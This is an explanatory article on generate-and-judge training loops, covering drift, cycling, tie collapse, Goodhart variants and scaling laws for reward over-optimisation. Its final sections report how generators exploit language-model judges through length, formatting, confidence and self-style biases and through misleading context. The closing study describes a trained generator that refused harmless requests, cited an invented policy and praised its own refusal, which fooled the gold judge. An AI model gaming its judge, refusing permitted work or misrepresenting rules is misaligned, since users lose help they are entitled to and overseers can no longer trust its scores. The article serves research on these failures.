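# How loops of generating and judging fail: drift, cycling and ties

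## How a loop of generating and judging works

A loop of generating and judging improves an AI system's output by repeated selection. A generator produces several candidate outputs, a judge scores or compares them, and the preferred candidates shape what the generator produces next. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of outputs and a model learns from their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method from early agents whose actions people scored directly, through a 2017 system that learned Atari games from human choices between stretches of play, to ChatGPT and its rivals.

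The procedure suits tasks that people can judge but cannot specify. Nobody has a formula for a good summary of a long text, yet most readers can pick the better of two. But the loop improves whatever the judge measures, which may not be what people want. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, include this dependence on the judge in their definition of self-improvement: a system helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". Loops fail in three main ways. The output can get worse while its score rises, the loop can return to earlier versions even though each new version beats the last, or the judge can stop being able to tell the candidates apart.

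### The parts of the loop

A system for summarising text has all the parts of such a loop. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, the **prompt** is a post by a 20-year-old man asking for tips for his first ever date. He and the girl will cycle to the beach the next day, but the weather is too poor for swimming.

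The generator then writes **candidates**. A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so repeating a prompt yields different drafts. Suppose the generator writes four. Draft A mentions the date, the beach and the request for tips. Draft B leaves out the beach. Draft C wrongly has the couple going swimming. Draft D has the same content as B but different wording.

In the **judgment** step, the judge scores each draft, for example 2 for A, 1 for B and D, and 0 for C. **Selection** then determines the training data, which can be the winner alone, a pair such as A and C, or all four drafts with their scores. In the **update**, training adjusts the generator's parameters so that drafts like A become more probable and drafts like C less so. The **next round** uses the updated generator and usually new posts.

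Two choices about the next round matter a good deal later on: whether to change the judge and what to compare new drafts with. Many loops keep one judge throughout, but Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to their labellers and retraining the models on everything collected so far. A new draft may be compared with drafts from the same generator, drafts from the previous round's generator, or a fixed reference. Stiennon and colleagues mixed these, pairing summaries from the current model, the initial model, several baselines and the people who wrote the posts.

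### Ways to judge

The judge can be a person, a reward model (a model trained on preference data to score each output with a single number), a prompted language model or an ordinary program. Chen and colleagues call all of these evaluators, and reserve "verifier" for those guaranteed to be sound, such as a proof checker.

The judgment can be a score for each candidate. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a candidate. A prompted language model can also score candidates, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for the specific prompt. If the prompt asks for a summary of a post, the criteria might be that the summary mentions the beach and adds nothing that isn't in the post.

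The judge can compare two drafts side by side and name the better one. Under a well-known instruction that Lambert reprints, a language model acting as judge must disregard the order and length of the answers and may declare a tie.

A program can also do the judging, typically by returning pass or fail. Unit tests can check code, and a mathematical answer can be compared with the known one. For the Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues set a limit of 48 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A program could confirm that a draft stays under that limit, but it could not so easily check that the draft is faithful to the post.

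Cost drives much of the choice between human and language model judges. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. He describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and synthetic data as less noisy but more biased. The difference matters in a loop because random errors tend to cancel over many judgments, whereas a consistent bias toward, say, long summaries pushes every update in the same direction.

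### From comparisons to a number

People find it easier to compare than to rate, but most training methods want a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate one number r and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two of them:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

With the scores above, r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, so the chance that A beats B is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A beats C, which is two points behind, with probability 0.88. B and D have equal scores, so each beats the other half the time. Adding ten points to every draft's score wouldn't change these probabilities, so a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their scale so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

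To train a reward model, developers collect pairs with a known winner and adjust the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected). If the model gives A a 73% chance of beating B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller picks A and 1.31 when the labeller picks B. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the two scores.

The model simplifies judging in two ways. First, it assigns each candidate one number, which puts all candidates in a single order. It therefore can't represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Second, its basic formula doesn't allow ties. Every comparison has a winner, and a close call shows up only as a probability near one half.

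### Proxy score and gold score

Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that convey the post faithfully to someone who reads only the summary. Their reward model predicts which summary a labeller would choose. That prediction is related to faithfulness, but a generator trained hard enough on it will produce summaries that score well without conveying the post faithfully.

The **proxy score** is the score the loop optimises. The **gold score** is a separate, more trusted score used to check whether the outputs are what people originally wanted. In the formal treatment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), nobody ever observes the gold reward, and the proxy is an estimate of it from a limited number of pairwise comparisons. Experimenters, however, need a gold score they can read. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used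 a large, fixed reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, which made both scores available for every output. This set-up treats the gold score as correct by definition, so it ignores any errors in that score as a measure of what people want. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent is a fresh round of human ratings or a test that was not used in training.

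Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that every type of judge leaves such a gap because all judges compress information. A reward model reduces many people's context-dependent judgments to one number. A language-model judge passes on another model's approximation of those judgments, including its blind spots. A program that checks final answers doesn't check how the generator reached them. In each case, outputs of quite different quality can get the same score; their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

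### Ways to use the verdict

The simplest use of the loop is **best-of-n** sampling, in which the system draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-4 on the Reddit post, for example, returns draft A. This doesn't train the generator, so the gain doesn't carry over to the next prompt. Rejection sampling, as Lambert calls it, makes the gain permanent by fine-tuning the generator on the winners.

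Selection changes how often each output appears, and **KL divergence** measures the size of that change. For a new distribution P and a starting distribution Q, it is the sum over all outputs of P × log(P/Q), in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a generator writes terse and full summaries equally often before training, and full ones 90% of the time afterward. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, though researchers often call it one. There are too many possible summaries to sum over, so in practice researchers sample outputs from the new generator and average log(P/Q). For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for four candidates and only 5.9 for a thousand.

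**Reinforcement learning** updates the generator, called the policy in this setting, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each summary's score:

R = r − β × log(P/Q)

Here P and Q are the probabilities of that summary under the current and the original generator, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average the penalty equals β times the KL divergence. The penalty makes the generator less likely to settle on one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes the same restraint as a budget, where the goal is to get the highest proxy score without exceeding a given divergence.

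An update also needs a baseline, since a score of 1 is better than expected for a hard post but worse than expected for an easy one. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second large model to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that model and compares each output with others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For the four drafts, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so A gets +1.41, C gets −1.41, and B and D get zero.

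**Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has a known best solution, in which each output's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Read backwards, this expresses the score through the generator's own probabilities:

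r = β × log(P/Q) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so the extra term cancels. Training can then work directly on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the chosen one (such as A) relative to the rejected one (such as C). Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. It becomes a loop when the updated generator writes new candidates and a judge labels them for another round of training.

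Finally, the loop can **rewrite a text or a prompt** without changing the model's parameters. For example, the system drafts a summary, a judge criticises it, and the system revises it until the judge has no more objections or the budget runs out. This improves only that one summary. If the loop instead rewrites the standing instruction "Summarise this post" and scores each wording by the summaries it produces, the improvement carries over to later posts.

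### What an engineer sees when the loop fails

**Drift** is movement away from the intended objective while the loop keeps running. In the summariser's logs, the proxy score rises round after round. People also periodically rate a fresh batch of summaries, and their ratings, the gold score, rise for a while, level off and then fall. The stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls is called over-optimisation, and its curves are regular enough to measure. Drift starts in the judgment step, because the proxy score differs from the gold score. Selection and update then make the drift worse by favouring the outputs that the judge overrates.

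In **cycling**, the loop returns to an earlier strategy even though each new generator beats the one before it. For example, each new summariser might win 58% of comparisons with its predecessor, yet the tenth version loses to the second or writes much the same summaries. This happens when the judge's preferences can run in a circle and the loop tests each new generator only against the latest one. A judge that changes between rounds can produce a similar record, because the early and late wins are then based on different standards.

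**Tie collapse** is a less obvious failure in which a growing share of comparisons ends without a usable verdict. All the drafts for a post may get the same score, or a language-model judge may answer "tie" or reverse its choice when the two drafts are swapped. Computing costs stay the same, but the summariser barely changes. Either the generator's drafts have become too alike or the judge is too coarse to detect the remaining differences, so the update has little signal to use. In GRPO, for example, a group of identical scores has no deviations from its mean. Forcing a choice between indistinguishable drafts is arguably worse, because the generator then trains on a randomly chosen winner and loser.

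## Drift against a judge that stays fixed

Drift is easiest to study when the judge never changes, so that one reward model scores every candidate in every round. Even then, the generator doesn't have to be clever for drift to occur. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the judge overestimates it, so keeping the highest-scoring candidate selects for both quality and overestimation.

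### Picking the best score also picks errors

Suppose a candidate's proxy score is its gold value plus the judge's error, and the two are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The errors average zero over all candidates but are positive on average among the winners. In best-of-10, the winner's proxy score averages about 2.2, and only half of that is gold value. The average proxy score rises to 3.5 in best-of-100 and 4.6 in best-of-1,000, while the average gold value rises to only 1.8 and 2.3.

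Gold value and error have the same distribution here and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each supplies half of any given total. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version for normal scores, which reads as follows when both averages are zero:

average gold value at proxy score u = u × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the error had three times the variance of the gold value, only a quarter of each point of proxy score would be real.

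The expected gold score never falls in this example. It is a fixed share of the expected maximum of n draws, which grows with n, so selecting from more candidates always helps, though the gold score rises by less than the proxy score. An engineer who knew the two variances could halve every proxy score to get an unbiased forecast of the gold score, but the same candidate would still win because halving leaves the order unchanged.

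### A rare feature that the judge overrates

Now give 1% of the candidates a feature that adds 5 to the proxy score and takes 3 off the gold score. In the summariser this might be a vivid detail that isn't in the post. Everything else stays as before, and the averages for the winning candidate become:

| Candidates drawn | Proxy score | Winners with the feature | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1% | −0.03 |
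| 10 | 2.45 | 9% | 0.72 |
| 50 | 4.01 | 36% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 4.77 | 56% | −0.70 |
| 1,000 | 7.13 | 99% | −1.90 |

About 90% of batches of ten contain no candidate with the feature, so selection mostly works on ordinary quality. In batches of 100, 63% contain at least one such candidate, and it usually wins. The gold score peaks at around ten candidates and loses all its gain by about fifty. The proxy score shows no sign of this decline. At 1,000 candidates, it is much higher than the 4.6 the same judge would give if the feature didn't exist.

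Checking outputs before optimisation wouldn't help much either, because someone who reads 50 random drafts has a 60% chance of seeing no example of the feature.

The gold score then recovers a little, to about −1.2 at 10,000 candidates. By that point nearly every candidate with a chance of being selected has the feature, so selection again favors the better ones among them. This recovery may not happen with a real reward model, which may have other blind spots that are rarer and worse.

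### Goodhart's law and its variants

Both examples are cases of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how it spread and became the popular version, which the paper credits to Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the popular version does not distinguish.

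**Regressional** Goodhart is the first example above, where the proxy is the goal plus noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and calls it the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can discount the score. **Extremal** Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to unusual cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with the rare feature.

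In **causal** Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers that happen to be long. A reward model that has learned to favour length will select longer answers, which needn't be more informative. **Adversarial** Goodhart requires a generator that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their measured curves might not hold for models that could.

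Whether noise alone can make the gold score fall depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, they do little harm. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

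*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the analysis to training with a KL penalty. Suppose the generator behaves as before, except that with a small probability c/t it produces an output that the judge overrates by at least t. This adds roughly c to the average proxy score. If q is the original probability of such outputs, the KL divergence is about (c/t) × log((c/t)/q). If the judge's error has an exponential tail, q shrinks like exp(−t), so the divergence stays near c however large t becomes. If the tail follows a power law, −log q grows only like log t, so the divergence falls toward zero as t increases. In the power-law case, a generator can therefore have a very high proxy score and almost no measured divergence, with a gold score no better than it started with.

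The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens that one of these models would score very highly. A generator that produced the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for 13.35 nats of divergence. However, their theorem that light-tailed errors let the gold score rise without limit requires errors that are independent of quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice. It doesn't hold in the example with the rare feature, because the overrated candidates are also the worse ones.

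### The first measured curves

Before 2022, researchers had often seen over-optimisation but had hardly measured it, because human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers kept a tenth of these for validation. The generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter model related to GPT-3.

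They plotted the gold score against KL divergence. The formula for best-of-n is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let q be an output's position when all possible outputs are ranked by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n selects the output at position q if the other n − 1 draws all rank below it, so its probability is multiplied by n × q^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log q). The average of log q for the highest of n uniform draws is −1/n, which gives the formula. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) treats this formula as an upper bound, since the true divergence is smaller if the same output can come up more than once.

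With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial generator's average gold score set to zero, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at e times that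 distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Small changes in β therefore move the reinforcement learning peak a long way. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the best-of-n peak from d = 1 to d = 2, but the reinforcement learning peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20. These values are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues did find that larger proxy models had smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly varied with size.

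Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They were more cautious about the reinforcement learning law near the start of training, where the formula has an infinite slope.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one of their small proxy models picked "A sponge" from ten candidates, with a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

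Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to regressional Goodhart and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They could rule out simple noise as the whole explanation because their gold score fell, which can't happen in the first example above. Their interpretation is plausible, but the experiments didn't isolate either mechanism.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

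### What a KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues found that the effect of a KL penalty resembled that of stopping training early. With the penalty, the generator reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. The gold score followed the same curve as without the penalty and stopped sooner. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, so a KL penalty might do more under other settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, already limited how far the generator could move from its recent versions. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

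The resemblance between a KL penalty and early stopping makes sense if the gold score depends only on the KL divergence. A penalised run settles where the penalty for moving further would outweigh the gain in proxy score, and an unpenalised run passes through the same point before continuing beyond it. In practice, early stopping requires somebody to check the gold score and halt the run, whereas a penalty requires somebody to guess the right strength in advance.

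Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the effect of guessing too weak a penalty. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, as distinct from the fitted β. In the best solution, which is also the starting point of DPO, each output's probability includes a factor of exp(proxy/λ). The proxy score is gold value plus error, so this factor equals exp(gold/λ) × exp(error/λ). The feature in the example above adds 5 to the proxy and takes 3 from the gold, an error of 8. This error alone multiplies the odds of such an output by about 7 at λ = 4, by 55 at λ = 2 and by almost 3,000 at λ = 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss in gold score, compared with optimising the gold score itself, grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. The result describes a perfect optimiser, and they ran no over-optimisation experiments.

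The same paper uses samples from the untrained generator alone to compute the highest average reward that any method could reach at each level of KL divergence. On a summarising task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit, though it needed almost 10,000 candidates per prompt at the highest KL divergence. PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below the limit, which agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently. The limit applies to the reward being optimised, so getting closer to it is an improvement only if that reward is trustworthy.

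Best-of-n has no penalty to tune, and its equivalent of early stopping is a smaller n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy too hard must reduce the true reward. It also introduces HedgeTune, a procedure that searches for how much selection to apply before stopping.

### How the safe distance grows with preference data

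Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but no clean law emerged. Below about 2,000 comparisons their reward models did little better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supply the missing law. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the gain in gold score is at most

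σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among the possible responses, and p is the fraction of those responses that could answer a given prompt. The smaller of the budget and the logarithm of the data sets the limit.

The proof treats alignment as choosing from a large pool of responses whose gold scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. It has two parts:

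1. **The KL budget.** Before optimisation the generator chooses without any knowledge of gold scores, so the score of its choice is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. Raising the average of such a draw by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²). A budget of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).
2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and they carry no information about the rest. Of those 2M, only about 2pM suit the prompt. Even someone who knew all their gold scores could do no better than pick the highest, and the expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds the mean by no more than σ√(2 log N). The extra 1 in the formula allows for prompts that none of the compared responses suit.

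Both limits apply at once, so the bound takes the minimum. To show that the bound is fairly tight, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among roughly √(2M) responses to get a complete ranking. They then choose the best of a random subset small enough to respect the KL budget. For large budgets and datasets, this method comes within a factor of √2 of the bound. It still works when the comparisons are noisy, because the share of comparisons a response wins becomes a reliable guide to its rank.

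They advise increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. However, the bound implies only that the extra budget brings no further gain, not that the gold score will fall. In their construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the data, and selecting too hard on such an estimate does no harm on average. The fall in real systems must come from reward models that are worse than this ideal.

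Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for one in M.

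This is good evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, increases √log M by 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker. A plain log M curve reached 0.990 on the same data and fitted slightly better when the smallest proxy had noisy labels, but the comparisons with the two larger proxies favoured the square root. The law also held up even though about a third of the noisy labels differed from the clean ones and the gold scores weren't really normal.

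The experiment didn't test human preferences. To imitate reinforcement learning, it reweighted a fixed pool of responses instead of training a generator. It also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts always increased together. How far to trust the 2.3 nats in an actual training run is therefore an open question.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

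In DPO, the fixed judge is the set of preference pairs. Training on those pairs can still move the generator too far, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained generators of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same pairs, and they tested seven strengths of KL restraint. The gold score was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, a fallible judge, rated the generator's summary above the dataset's own.

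For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the restraint was loose, training often reached its best result a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, and the summaries got worse after that. The smallest generator began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other two methods did, and showed little or no over-optimisation with the largest generator.

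The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't settle which formula describes it. The usual training statistics didn't help to locate the peak, because the loss and the accuracy on preference pairs were only weakly related to the win rate. Correcting for length didn't remove the eventual fall.

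The likely cause is that very different sets of probabilities can minimize the loss. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset has two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. If the original generator gave these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest when they remain equally likely. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% meet this condition, and so do 1%, 1% and 98%. The loss therefore doesn't prevent training from moving nearly all the probability to the third answer, which never appeared in the data.

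Rafailov and colleagues saw the same thing in a small artificial environment with a single preference pair. Training reduced the probability of both sequences in the pair and gave substantial probability to sequences that the data didn't contain. A reward model can make similar mistakes on unfamiliar outputs, but a separate search has to find them. In DPO the generator's own probabilities define the implied score, so an error in the score is also an error in the generator.

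### Several judges instead of one

If one reward model overrates some outputs by accident, others trained slightly differently may not. An ensemble therefore scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used five reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

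They repeated the set-up of Gao and colleagues with open models and mislabelled a quarter of the pairs to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, taking the ensemble's lowest score and penalising disagreement between its members both prevented over-optimisation. The plain mean failed with noisy labels, since one badly mistaken member can still pull it up. With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times stronger, which clearly lowered the gold score. Four or five members gave most of the benefit.

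Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on optimised outputs, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies.

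This diversity helped. In best-of-n summarising with the largest of these models, the selected summaries beat the original generator's output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. But pretraining several models is expensive, and even this kind of ensemble didn't stop the generator from exploiting errors that all its members shared. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's replies were in list format, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post, but when the target was factual accuracy, they became shorter and lost their numbers.

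Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles disagree mainly about close calls. Far from the training data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later made this precise. As reward models are added, independent errors average out at a rate of one over the square root of the number of models, and the generator converges to what it would be under their average judgment, including any bias in that average.

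In the earlier example, averaging five judges with independent noise reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.2, but it doesn't remove an error they all share. If all five overrate the rare feature equally, the gold score for best-of-10 rises from 0.72 to 0.99, while the score for best-of-100 falls from −0.70 to −0.82. Best-of-100 gets worse because, with less noise in the scores, candidates with the feature stand out more and are chosen more often.

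Another remedy is to penalize unusual outputs even when the judges agree about them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. If the prediction is poor, the response is probably unusual, and the method lowers its score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but with the lowered scores it kept rising. The problems have known answers, so accuracy could be measured without using a second reward model as the gold standard. The penalty must not be too strong, because an unusual answer can also be unusually good, and the paper finds that an earlier pessimistic method rejects such answers too readily.

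## What generators learn to exploit in language-model judges

Unlike a reward model, a language-model judge follows written instructions and may reason at length before it gives a score. A developer can change its standard by rewriting its instructions instead of collecting new preference data. Reasoning can also expose mistakes that only show up when the judge works through the answer step by step, such as an error partway through a calculation.

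A language-model judge receives its instructions and the candidate as one text, so a candidate can contain sentences that change how the judge interprets its task. A scalar reward model has no instructions to reinterpret. A generator trained against a language-model judge can therefore exploit the judge's biases, as it would with a reward model, and can also mislead the judge with false context.

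### Length, formatting, confidence and familiar style

Language-model judges have a well-documented bias towards longer answers. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a fair test has to compare judges with people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that its judges chose the longer of two responses 65% of the time on average, and that ten of the twelve favoured length more than human raters did. Not every judge has this bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on answers padded with filler and on answers cut short. All five usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, but Claude and GPT-4o marked down the padding. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise answers overall, so a generator trained against it would probably drift towards shorter answers.

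Judges can reward formatting in place of content. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that rich formatting and invented references sway both human and language-model judges. To separate the effect of formatting from that of content, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) presents wrong answers with equations, headings and labelled steps and leaves the correct answers in plain text. A judge that attends only to content would still choose the correct answers.

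The same benchmark tests the effect of confidence by making the wrong answers assertive and the correct ones hesitant. Language models seem to penalise expressions of uncertainty, while people don't, according to research reviewed in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). Training a generator against such a judge would remove its hedges, whether or not they were justified.

A judge may also favour text in its own style. This is hard to measure because the judge's model may simply write better answers, so *PRIMEAPE* subtracts the preference that human raters and six unrelated judges show for the same generator. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a detailed rubric doesn't remove the bias. One proposed cause is that a model finds its own text easy to predict. Yet among the most predictable outputs on a coding benchmark, the paper's measure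 of self-preference was still 1.48, where 1 would mean equal treatment. It was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

### From a bias to an exploit

A judge can have a serious weakness that training never finds, because the generator never writes anything that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combines the two conditions in one number. If each training step uses N responses, a fraction p of them show some flawed pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern with probability f, then the number of flawed responses that earn a reward per step is about

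N × p × f

If a step uses 256 responses, a pattern that appears once in 10,000 responses and always gets past the judge is rewarded about once every 39 steps. A pattern that appears in 5% of responses and gets past the judge 30% of the time is rewarded nearly four times per step, so it will probably spread first, even though the judge usually catches it.

The paper's main experiments used a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and seven judges. In four additional runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and the formula was used to predict which other pattern would take over. Its predictions were right three times, while predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were never right. Four runs are few, but they suggest that when one weakness is patched, the generator often learns to exploit another.

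### When the gold judge is misled as well

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason hold up better in training. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which rated responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 rated examples. The ordinary judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

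Liu and colleagues used these judges to reward three generators of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which they trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The prompts were general requests, such as for essays and advice, whose answers can't be checked by a program. They then scored the generators on 1,000 new prompts with both the training judge and the gold judge.

Generators trained with ordinary judges showed the familiar over-optimisation. Most eventually received the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their gold score peaked and then fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

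With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From the scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

The outputs, however, showed that the generator built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with the smaller of these two judges had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, cited an invented policy that forbade them, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected. In an example they reproduce, the gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal full marks. The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulation, and further rewrites aimed at this strategy didn't help.

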